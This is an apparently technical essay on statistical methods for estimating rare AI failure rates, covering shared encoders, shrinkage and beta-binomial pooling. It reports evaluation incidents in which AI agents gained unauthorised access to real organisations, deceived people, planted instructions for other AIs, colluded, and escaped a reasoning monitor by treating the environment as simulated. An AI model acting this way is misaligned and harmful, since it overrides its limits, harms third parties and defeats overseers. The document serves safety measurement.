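# Estimating rare AI failures and capabilities by transfer from common ones

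## Rare failures, few samples and models with shared parts

Safety evaluations of AI models mostly work by counting. An evaluator runs a model on a set of prompts or tasks and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. This is enough for common failures, but a rare failure, often among the most serious, may appear once or not at all in thousands of runs. The developer then has very little evidence for estimating how often it will happen in public use. Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day.

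Statisticians have long handled groups with few samples by basing their estimates partly on similar groups with more samples. In AI safety, each group is a category of failure or capability, such as deception or help with malware. A neural network can share information between categories through parts that all of them use. Whether the resulting estimate can be trusted depends first on what quantity it estimates.

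### The quantity to estimate

A language model picks its output partly at random, so the same prompt can end well on one run and badly on the next. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and define the failure probability as the expected value of an indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the output has the unwanted property and 0 if it does not. In deployment the prompts vary too, so the rate for category $k$ averages over both kinds of chance:

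$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,P(\Phi_k(y) = 1 \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a stated distribution $D$, $y$ is the model's output, and $\Phi_k$ is the indicator for the category. Most evaluations sample many prompts. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), they draw only one or a few outputs per prompt, and repeated sampling finds at least one harmful output for significantly more of the prompts.

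The distribution $D$ is easy to forget, and changing it can change the estimated rate by many orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and reports six in which it gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a seventh run, from a batch that the first search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another case of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The company also rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, in which its model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. These figures can all be correct because each comes from a different mix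 of models and tasks, so a rate means very little unless that mix is reported with it.

### Where direct testing runs out

Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ independent runs and sees no failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

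After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. On a service with a billion similar queries a day, that rate would mean a million failures daily. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure.

Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. The number of failures in $n$ runs averages $np$ and, when $p$ is small, has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative standard error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of the rate, is therefore about $1/\sqrt{np}$, which depends only on the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 30% takes $1/0.3^2$, or about 11, expected failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means roughly 1.1 million runs, and reducing the error to 10% would take ten million.

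With only 10,000 runs at the same rate of 1 in 100,000, a test cannot produce an estimate close to the truth. About nine such tests in ten contain no failures, so the estimate is zero. The rest contain at least one, so the estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses how to score such estimates, and calls for a measure that stays finite when the estimate is exactly zero and can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. Because rare failures are so hard to estimate, standards of accuracy in this area are loose. Anthropic, for example, reports as a success that 86% of its forecasts of dangerous answers fell within a factor of ten of the true risk.

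Even a single run is slow and expensive for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, 1.1 million runs would take about 1,250 years of running time. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to pay for the machines and check the transcripts.

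### The 122 runs of July 2026

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real case from last summer. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action over the internet against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

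Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a relative standard error of about 30%, so the overall count just about meets the standard set out above. Counts for more specific questions are too small to meet it. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. The ranges below apply the standard exact method to these counts and assume that runs are independent.

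| Runs | Number | With unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

Splitting the data by kind of action leaves even fewer examples of each. AISI's post describes an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, attempts to deceive real people, instructions planted for other AI systems to find and execute, and collaboration between agents being tested at the same time, but it gives no count for each. Schneier (2026) quotes the post in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, and a reader's comment there lists seven actions from the worst run, citing the tables in AISI's technical report. They fall into six kinds: research on the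 project's maintainers, concealment of identity, the code attack itself, planted instructions (twice), setting up email, and targeted phishing. The comment is unverified and therefore weak evidence, but if it is right, this one run supplied more than a third of all the catalogued actions, and five of the six kinds occurred only once in it.

If a kind of action appeared in only one of the 122 runs, the observed rate would be 0.8%, and the 95% range would run from 0.02% to 4.5%, a factor of more than 200. AISI would need about 1,350 runs to measure a rate of that size with a 30% error.

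Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files for reuse, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions were less independent than the runs. AISI says they clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from a single sustained line of activity.

$D$ is a problem here too. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the task appeared to have no solution within its intended scope. Willison (2026), on his blog, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI had not anticipated behaviour of that severity, and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It is also unlikely to sample the same conditions again. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*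 (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume, now with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

### A shared encoder with a head for each category

A predictor trained only on the rare category would have all of these problems. Yang and colleagues point out that when a failure occurs once in $1/\mu$ ordinary runs, training a model to score how close an output comes to that failure is "a difficult rare-event problem in its own right".

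The proposed remedy is to train one network on all the categories together. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (Saxena, Pesántez-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to predict the temperature at which the buds of different grape cultivars freeze. Some cultivars have decades of measurements, while others have few. The network has a common base, with a separate output for each cultivar attached to the base's last layer of features. The procedure can be adapted to failures of AI models as follows.

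1. A shared encoder turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features. Every category uses the same features.
2. Each category $k$ has a head, a small output layer that turns the features into a probability: $\hat p_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the weights $w_k$ say how much each feature counts for this category, and $b_k$ is a constant.
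3. Training adjusts the encoder and all the heads at once to minimise a summed loss, $\sum_k \lambda_k \sum_{(x,z) \in S_k} \ell(\hat p_k(x), z)$. Here $S_k$ holds the labelled examples for category $k$, $z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ penalises predictions that are far from the label, and the optional weights $\lambda_k$ let some categories count for more.
4. To get a rate, the evaluator draws $m$ fresh inputs from $D$ and averages the predictions: $\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \hat p_k(x_j)$.

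The encoder may have millions of adjustable parameters, which are fitted mostly to data from the well-sampled categories, the sources. Data from the rare category, the target, only has to fit that category's own head. With 1,000 features, the head has 1,001 parameters, which is still a lot to estimate from a handful of failures.

Engineers call this arrangement hard sharing. In soft sharing, each category has its own copy of the whole network, and training penalises differences between the copies. This lets the categories differ more but takes more memory and computing. Saxena and colleagues chose hard sharing and found the largest gains for the cultivars with the least data. They warned that hard sharing may be more prone to negative transfer, in which the source data make the target's result worse.

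Grapes are an easier case than safety failures, however. A neglected cultivar has few measurements, but each one is a temperature that helps locate the curve. A rare failure category may have a hundred thousand labels, but nearly all of them are zero, so most of them carry little information.

The network's role also depends on what $x$ contains. If $x$ is a finished transcript, including the output, the network is a detector, which classifies whether a failure has already happened. If $x$ is only the prompt, the network is a forecaster, which estimates the probability that a failure will follow. The two are easy to confuse because they can have the same architecture, but only the forecaster gets around the sampling problem. Averaging a perfect detector's outputs over 10,000 transcripts gives the fraction that are failures, which is the same estimate as direct testing. A forecaster, however,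 can assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a prompt that has never yet led to a failure.

An imperfect detector is worse than direct testing by hand. With one false alarm per 1,000 transcripts and a true rate of 1 in 100,000, false alarms outnumber real failures by a hundred to one. Forecasters still depend on a detector to label the training data, and its mistakes carry over into the labels. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four incidents again. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning described the environment as simulated.

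### Bias, variance, level and ranking

Direct counting has no bias, meaning that if an evaluator could repeat the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true rate. All of its error is variance, the spread of estimates from one repetition to the next. Borrowing adds some bias but reduces the variance. Since the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, borrowing lowers it when the variance falls by more than the squared bias it adds.

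For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a count over 10,000 runs has a relative standard error of about 320%. An estimate borrowed from common failures that is always exactly double the true rate has a relative error of only 100%. At 100,000 runs the two methods are equally accurate, and at 1.1 million the count is clearly better. But nobody knows in advance whether the borrowed estimate is off by a factor of two or two hundred. More source data will not remove this bias, and the spread of the estimates does not reveal it, so an evaluator can end up with a narrow interval around a wrong number. The usual way to limit the borrowing is partial pooling, which gives some weight to each category's own data.

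An evaluator can try to transfer both the level and the ranking from common failures to rare ones. The level is how often a failure happens, and the ranking is which inputs or models are more prone to it. In the head's formula, adding to the constant $b_k$ raises the level without changing the ranking of prompts. Adding 2.3, for example, multiplies every small probability by about ten.

Other categories help much more with ranking prompts by risk than with estimating the overall failure rate. If $\ell$ is the usual log loss, with no penalty or constraint on $b_k$, then at the minimum of the loss the average prediction over a category's training examples equals the observed failure frequency in them, however good the encoder is. A category with three failures in 10,000 examples gets an average prediction of 3 in 10,000, and the fitted rate for a category with no failures approaches zero. The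 encoder can therefore help the target's head rank prompts by risk, but it gives no information about the overall failure rate on inputs like those in training. To transfer that rate as well, the design needs something more, such as a penalty that ties the constants of different categories together.

Anthropic's simulated scenario shows the same difference between models. Mythos 5 did severe harm in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. That ranking might well hold in other settings, but neither percentage indicates how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to occur at all.

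A forecaster is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 1% of the prompts to which it assigns a 1% chance of failure end in failure. A forecaster can correctly rank every prompt by its risk of failure and still give probabilities that are wrong by a factor of 100. Checking calibration directly at a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million runs.

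### Where the borrowed data can come from

An estimate of a new model's failure rate can draw on data from other models as well as from other categories. It can use rates measured for similar models, or samples from a version of the model made to fail more often. Yang and colleagues take the second approach. They alter a model's weights until the failure becomes common, sample from the altered copy, and reweight the results to estimate the original's rate, a technique known as importance sampling.

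An evaluator can also estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs from its more common parts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare probability into a product of conditional probabilities, each for reaching the next level of a score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. The agent in AISI's worst run looked up a project's maintainers, created fake accounts, submitted malicious code and used the accounts to press for approval. If many more runs get through the early steps than the late ones, an evaluator can measure how often each step follows the previous one and multiply those rates, without having to observe the whole sequence eleven times.

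## Theory of pooling failure rates across categories

The simplest way to share information between categories, called shrinkage, moves each category's observed failure rate part of the way towards the average of the others. It uses only the number of prompts tested and the number of failures seen in each category. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that shrinkage reduces the total error over all the categories, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error for any particular category, which is what an evaluator concerned with one grave category needs.

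### Stein's result

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate $k$ quantities, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and has one noisy measurement $X_i$ of each. The noise is independent across measurements and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The obvious estimate of $\theta_i$ is $X_i$. Its expected squared error is 1, so the expected total squared error is $k$.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when $k$ is three or more, another estimator has a smaller expected total, whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no such estimator exists. Stein had believed that the usual method could not be beaten, and thanked two colleagues for helping to break down that conviction. A simple formula came in 1961 from James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*:

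$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{\sum_j X_j^2}\right) X_i$$

The formula shrinks every measurement towards zero by the same proportion. The expected total error is 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises towards $k$ as they move away from zero. For six quantities, it lies between 2 and 6, compared with 6 for the raw measurements. The formula can instead shrink the measurements towards any guess fixed in advance, or towards their average if $k-3$ replaces $k-2$.

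To see why the total falls, multiply every measurement by some number $c$. The expected total error becomes

$$c^2 k + (1-c)^2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. If $c$ is slightly below 1, say $1-\varepsilon$, the variance falls by about $2\varepsilon k$, while the squared bias rises by only $\varepsilon^2 \sum \theta_i^2$. A small enough amount of shrinkage therefore always helps. The best amount depends on $\sum \theta_i^2$, which nobody knows, but the measurements give a good idea of it. Noise spreads them out, so that $\sum X_i^2$ averages $k + \sum \theta_i^2$, and the best multiplier is roughly $1 - k/\sum X_i^2$. James and Stein's formula is a refined version of this.

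Shrinkage can work even when the quantities are unrelated, but the gain is large only if their true values are fairly close together compared with the noise. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that end in a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinking towards the group's mean cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

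Roberto Clemente was one of the three players whose estimates the formula made worse. He had started the season at .400, the formula pulled him down to .290, and he hit .346 over the remaining games. The harm was slight in his case but can be much larger. Stein pointed out that other unknown quantities cannot make one particular quantity easier to estimate, so a gain in the total must come with a loss for some of its parts. Suppose that 99 of 100 true values are zero, the last is 10, and each raw measurement has an expected squared error of 1. The best multiplier is then one half, which reduces the expected total squared error from 100 to about 50. The outlier accounts for about 25 of that 50, up from 1 for its raw measurement. The multiplier therefore suits an evaluator who cares about the average error over all 100 categories, but one who mainly wants to know about the outlier should use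 its raw measurement.

### From measurements to failure counts

Stein's setting assumes that every quantity is measured with the same amount of noise. Safety categories differ in sample size by factors of a thousand, and estimates for those with fewer prompts should shrink more. Efron and Morris adapted the method to unequal noise and applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, had a very noisy measurement, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above. The second-highest city had a precise measurement, and its estimate fell only from 21% to 19% above. The first city dropped to twelfth place, so with unequal samples shrinkage can change the ranking as well as the level. The standard James–Stein variants don't shrink noisier estimates more, which is one reason *SureMap*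 (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a different estimator for AI evaluation.

A second difficulty is that Stein's guarantee does not carry over exactly to counts. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved that Stein's effect cannot occur when the data can take only finitely many values, and a test of 100 prompts can produce only the counts from 0 to 100. If a category's true failure rate is zero, its raw count always gives the right rate, so any shrinkage towards a positive average makes the estimate worse. Shrinkage still helps over a wide range of rates, but very rare failures have rates close to this zero case.

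### The beta-binomial model

A hierarchical model works with the counts directly. It treats each category's failure rate $p$ as a draw from a population of rates, described by a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Before any testing, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. This is the prior. If $n$ independent prompts then produce $y$ failures, the probability of that result is proportional to $p^{y}(1-p)^{n-y}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

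$$p^{\alpha+y-1}(1-p)^{\beta+n-y-1}$$

The result, called the posterior, is another beta distribution, with $\alpha+y$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+n-y$ in place of $\beta$. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. Writing $\kappa$ for $\alpha+\beta$ and $m$ for the prior mean $\alpha/\kappa$, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\alpha+y}{\kappa+n} = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot m$$

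This is a weighted average of the category's own rate, $y/n$, and the prior mean, $m$. The prior counts as $\kappa$ extra prompts with a failure rate of $m$. (A case study for Stan, a statistical programming language, counts the prior's failures as $\alpha-1$ rather than $\alpha$, so that a flat prior counts as no data, but the formula for the estimate is the same.) When $\kappa$ is zero, each category's estimate is its own rate. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the estimates for all categories approach $m$, which is complete pooling. Values of $\kappa$ in between give partial pooling.

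If five categories with 100,000 prompts each have failure rates of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4%, their average gives $m = 1\%$. Their spread gives $\kappa$, because the variance of a beta distribution is $m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)$. The variance of the five rates is 0.00001, and only about a hundredth of that is sampling noise. Subtracting the noise and solving gives a $\kappa$ of about 1,000, so $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 990.

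A sixth category has only 100 prompts. If none fails, its estimate is $10/1{,}100$, or about 0.9%. If five fail, the estimate is $15/1{,}100$, or about 1.4%, although the raw rate is 5%. The sixth category's own data would count for much more under a prior with the same mean but worth only 50 prompts.

| Prior | Weight on the category's own data | Estimate after 0 failures in 100 | Estimate after 5 failures in 100 |
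|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw rate) | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Worth 50 prompts | 67% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Worth 1,000 prompts | 9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Complete pooling | almost 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The choice of $\kappa$ strongly affects the estimate, but $\kappa$ remains very uncertain even with half a million prompts. That many prompts give precise failure rates for the five categories, but five categories are too few to estimate precisely how much rates vary between categories. If true rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range for $\kappa$ is about 120 to 2,800. For a category with five failures in 100 prompts, the estimated failure rate would be 2.8% with $\kappa$ at 120 and 1.1% with $\kappa$ at 2,800.

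A fuller analysis treats $m$ and $\kappa$ as unknown too and averages over their plausible values. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a beta-binomial model to benchmark scores and notes that its posterior then has no closed formula, so evaluators have to approximate it numerically. Safety researchers already use such methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet, modeled its five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. It kept a partially pooled model after comparing how well each version predicted held-out observations.

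How different can the sixth category be before borrowing does more harm than good? Comparing the expected squared errors shows that the pooled estimate beats the raw rate when

$$(p-m)^2 < p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2}{\kappa}\right)$$

With 100 prompts and a prior worth 1,000 prompts, this holds for true rates between about 0.35% and 2.8%. That range is considerably wider than the range of the five known categories, but even its lower end is far above 1 in 100,000.

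### Exchangeability

The calculation treats the sixth category as one more draw from the population that produced the other five. This assumes the rates are exchangeable, which *Hierarchical Models*, a set of online statistics notes, defines as having a joint prior that does not depend on how the rates are numbered. The rates may differ widely, but the evaluator must not know anything beforehand that makes one category's rate more likely to be high or low than another's.

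*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a solution to a textbook problem, shows how much knowing the categories' names can matter. The problem concerns the divorce rates of eight American states, including Utah, where the rate is likely to be especially low, and Nevada, where it is likely to be especially high. If we know which rates belong to Utah and Nevada, we should give each of those states its own prior. Without the names, we can treat all eight states as exchangeable, but the prior still has to allow for one low and one high rate among them. Seven of the rates lie between 5.4 and 7.8 per thousand people, and the eighth is 13.9. The solution's prior gives about a 4% chance of a value at least that high. Under a single bell curve fitted to the other seven, the eighth rate would be more than eight standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible.

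Evaluators know what each category is, and they usually have a reason for singling out the one whose failure rate they want to estimate. Its rate may be far below the others if it is especially serious, because developers have probably trained their models hardest against it, or above them if an incident drew attention to it. The choice of source categories also distorts the prior, because categories with many recorded failures tend to be those where failures are common.

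Suppose the sixth category's true rate is 1 in 100,000. After 100 prompts without a failure, the estimate of 0.9% is about 900 times too high. Under the prior worth 1,000 prompts, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is less than one in a quadrillion, so the prior nearly rules out the true rate before testing begins. Even after 10,000 prompts without a failure, the estimate is still 0.09%, three times the 95% upper bound that the same prompts would give without borrowing from other categories. The expected estimate comes within a factor of two of the true rate only after about a million prompts, and by then direct counting is more accurate.

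The opposite error is more dangerous. If the true rate is 5%, a typical test of 100 prompts gives five failures and an estimate of 1.4%, so the model looks almost four times safer than it is. The prior worth 50 prompts reduces both errors, but the estimate for a category that does resemble the others then keeps two thirds of the sampling noise in the raw rate.

### Priors for a category that stands apart

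The most direct way to build known differences between categories into the model is to use covariates, which are measurable features of a category, such as its severity or the number of steps a failure takes. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, give the example of schools, whose results can depend on features such as whether they are public or private. Morris, in a paper for a 1982 statistics meeting, replaced the single average with a regression, so that each estimate moves towards the value its covariates predict. The categories then have to be exchangeable only in how far they depart from those predictions. Survey statisticians use similar models for small area estimation, which *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI testing.

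Estimating the effect of a covariate takes data, and here too the relevant data points are categories. Suppose the five known rates fall steadily with severity, from 1.4% at grade 1 to 0.6% at grade 5. A straight line fits them perfectly and predicts a plausible 0.4% at grade 6, but an impossible minus 0.2% at grade 9. Modelling the logarithm of the rate would avoid negative predictions, but five points still cannot show whether the trend continues beyond the measured grades, where the most severe category will often lie.

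Stein recommended splitting a large collection into natural groups and shrinking within each one. Hierarchical models of drug side effects do something similar when they group effects by the part of the body. However, each group then has fewer members to learn from. Shrinking six categories towards their average by the James–Stein formula can remove at most half of the total error, while shrinking them within two groups of three removes none, because the factor $k-3$ is zero for a group of $k=3$. A category unlike any other ends up in a group of its own, so data from other categories cannot improve its estimate.

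If the evaluator does not know which group a category belongs to, the prior can be a mixture of several beta distributions, much like the solution to the divorce problem. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses beta mixtures to evaluate a single AI system on a small number of trials. A mixture can have several separate peaks instead of giving one clear estimate. The divorce solution has three peaks because the eighth state's divorce rate could be low, medium or high.

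Another approach is to give the prior heavier tails, so that it assigns more probability to extreme rates. A thin-tailed prior pulls a category strongly towards the average even when the category's own data clearly disagree with it, but with heavier tails the pull weakens as the disagreement grows. Efron and Morris got a similar effect with a simpler rule, which limits how far any estimate may move from its own measurement. In one version, the limit cut the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the method's overall reduction in error. Clemente's estimate became .351, very close to his later .346. But the rule also limits the correction of measurements that are extreme only by chance. Thurman Munson was unlucky in his first 45 attempts, hitting .178, and went on to hit .316. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, while the limit held it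 at .218.

In the six-category example, heavy tails matter only when the data contradict the average. We can model the logarithm of the failure rate with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on 1% with a scale of 0.3, which is close to the spread of the five known rates. Five failures in 100 prompts then give an estimate of 3.3% instead of 1.4%. No failures in 100 give 0.8% instead of 0.9%. This change is small because a category with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing 100 prompts without a failure.

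After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the heavy-tailed prior gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 50,000, while the beta prior worth 1,000 prompts still gives about 1 in 1,100. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the first estimate is much closer. But the prompts alone show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300. How far below that the estimate falls depends on the shape of the prior's tail, and five ordinary categories provide almost no information about that shape. Drug trials use a related method, the robust mixture prior, which adds a vague component to the main prior, and someone must choose how much weight to give that component.

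An evaluator can also get a valid estimate without assuming that the categories are similar. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines automatic scores with trusted labels and uses what the tasks share only to make the estimate more precise. The number of trusted labels then limits the precision, because even if humans check 100 automatic scores and disagree with none, the scorer's error rate could still be 3%.

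## Theory of shared features with separate heads

Shrinkage uses only the number of prompts tested and the number of failures seen in each category. A shared encoder also uses the content of the prompts, through features such as whether a request concerns computer security or whether an agent has a chance to hide its actions. The categories no longer need similar failure rates, because failures that occur on 1 prompt in 100,000 can depend on exactly the same features as failures that occur on 1 in 100. This approach instead assumes that the categories share features, which is harder to check than whether their failure rates are similar.

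Caruana observed in 1997 that networks can benefit from learning several tasks together, where a task is any prediction problem with its own labels (here, a category). In 2000, Baxter gave a guarantee for learning shared features, which Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin believe was the first general one (*On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, 2020). He treated tasks as random draws from a population, much as a hierarchical model treats rates. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues bounded the error on a new task by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of source tasks, and the other to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples of the new task. Neither term depends on the number of examples per source task, so with ten source categories, adding a million prompts to each would not reduce the first term. No better result is possible in Maurer's framework.

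### The cost of an encoder and the cost of a head

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin got past this limit by assuming that the source categories are diverse, in a sense defined below, instead of treating them as random draws. In their model, the labels of category $j$ depend on the input $x$ through $f_j(h(x))$, where $h$ is the true shared encoder and $f_j$ is the category's true head. Learning has two stages:

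1. Fit one encoder and $t$ heads together, using $n$ examples from each of the $t$ source categories.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a new head to $m$ examples of the target category.

Let $H$ be the set of encoders that training can choose from and $F$ the set of heads. $C(H)$ and $C(F)$ measure how complex these sets are, which in simple cases means roughly how many parameters there are to fit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds the excess loss, meaning how much worse the average loss on new target inputs is than with the true encoder and head:

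$$\text{excess loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + t\,C(F)}{nt}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}}$$

The first term comes from fitting one encoder and $t$ heads to the $nt$ source examples. Unlike Maurer's first term, it shrinks as the number of examples per category grows. The second term comes from fitting only one head to the $m$ target examples. Without the source categories, the encoder would also have to be fitted to the target examples, and the bound would be about $\sqrt{(C(H)+C(F))/m}$.

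Tripuraneni and colleagues give a more concrete version for a head that predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of features. If the input has $d$ numbers, the encoder reduces them to $r$ features, and the target has $m$ examples, then the target's term is $\sqrt{r/m}$, compared with $\sqrt{d/m}$ for learning the target alone. With 1,000 input numbers and ten features, the target needs about a hundredth as many examples to make its term equally small. This version of the theorem also requires a great deal of source data, because every source category must have at least some constant multiple of $d$ examples.

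### Task diversity

The quantity $\nu$ in the bound measures task diversity. Training uses only labels that depend on the true features, not the features themselves. If no source head uses a particular feature, an encoder that gets that feature wrong can still fit all the source data.

For any candidate encoder $h'$, let $\bar d(h')$ be the extra loss from using $h'$ instead of the true encoder, averaged over the source categories, with the best possible head fitted to each. Let $d_0(h')$ be the same extra loss for the least favourable target head that the evaluator wants to allow for. The source categories are $(\nu, \epsilon)$-diverse if, for every $h'$,

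$$d_0(h') \;\le\; \frac{\bar d(h')}{\nu} + \epsilon$$

An encoder that works for the sources must also work for the target when $\nu$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, but when $\nu$ is close to zero, even a nearly perfect fit to the sources is little evidence of how well the encoder works for the target. If the heads are weighted sums, $\nu$ depends on how much weight the source heads together put on the direction they weight least.

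Suppose that only two features matter: whether a prompt asks for forbidden information, and whether an agent has a chance to hide what it has done. Twenty source categories cover different kinds of harmful request, from malware to fraud, and their heads use only the request feature. The head for the target category, concealment, uses only the opportunity feature. An encoder that gets the request feature right but replaces the opportunity feature with prompt length fits all twenty source categories perfectly. No target head can correct for this, because the encoder's output doesn't contain the opportunity feature. Here $\nu$ is zero, and adding another million prompts or another two hundred kinds of harmful request would not change it.

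One source category that uses the missing feature makes a large difference. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) analyses a case in which $T-1$ categories use one direction and a single category uses the other. Earlier upper bounds on the error in the learned features, measured from 0 to 1, grew in proportion to $\sqrt{dT/n}$, so each additional similar category made the guarantee worse. With $d=100$ input numbers, $T=100$ categories and $n=10{,}000$ examples of each, that expression equals 1, the maximum error, so it guarantees nothing. The paper proves that a suitable method achieves $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.1 here if we ignore constants, provided that $T$ is not much larger than $n$. But the one useful category could give about the same precision by itself, so the other 99 do not help to find the missing feature, although they no longer weaken the guarantee.

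An encoder with limited capacity may drop the rare feature even when one source category needs it. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) shows more generally that encoders optimised for different families of tasks need not select the same features. An evaluator who can add one more well-sampled category should therefore choose one where the model fails for different reasons than in the categories already covered, even if another kind of harmful request would be easier to test.

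### Bias that more data cannot remove

Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, call source categories $(\nu, \mu)$-transferable to a target if every candidate encoder satisfies

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \nu \times \text{source error} + \mu$$

where both errors assume the best possible heads for that encoder. Their $\nu$ multiplies the source error, so a small value is good, the reverse of the earlier convention. They call $\mu$ "the bias introduced by transfer". The $\epsilon$ in the definition of Tripuraneni and colleagues does much the same job, but Xu and Tewari carry $\mu$ through as a separate term in their bound on the target's error. The other terms shrink as source and target data accumulate, while $\mu$ stays the same.

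In the two-feature example, $\mu$ is the loss from predicting concealment without knowing whether there was an opportunity for it. Suppose that 1% of prompts offer such an opportunity, that the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of these, and that it never fails on the rest. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A head without the opportunity feature can learn this average if it has enough target failures, but it assigns about 1 in 100,000 to every prompt, so its forecasts are useless for ranking prompts by risk. If the model is later deployed on agent tasks where half of the prompts offer an opportunity, the true rate rises to 1 in 2,000, but the forecast remains at 1 in 100,000, which is 50 times too low.

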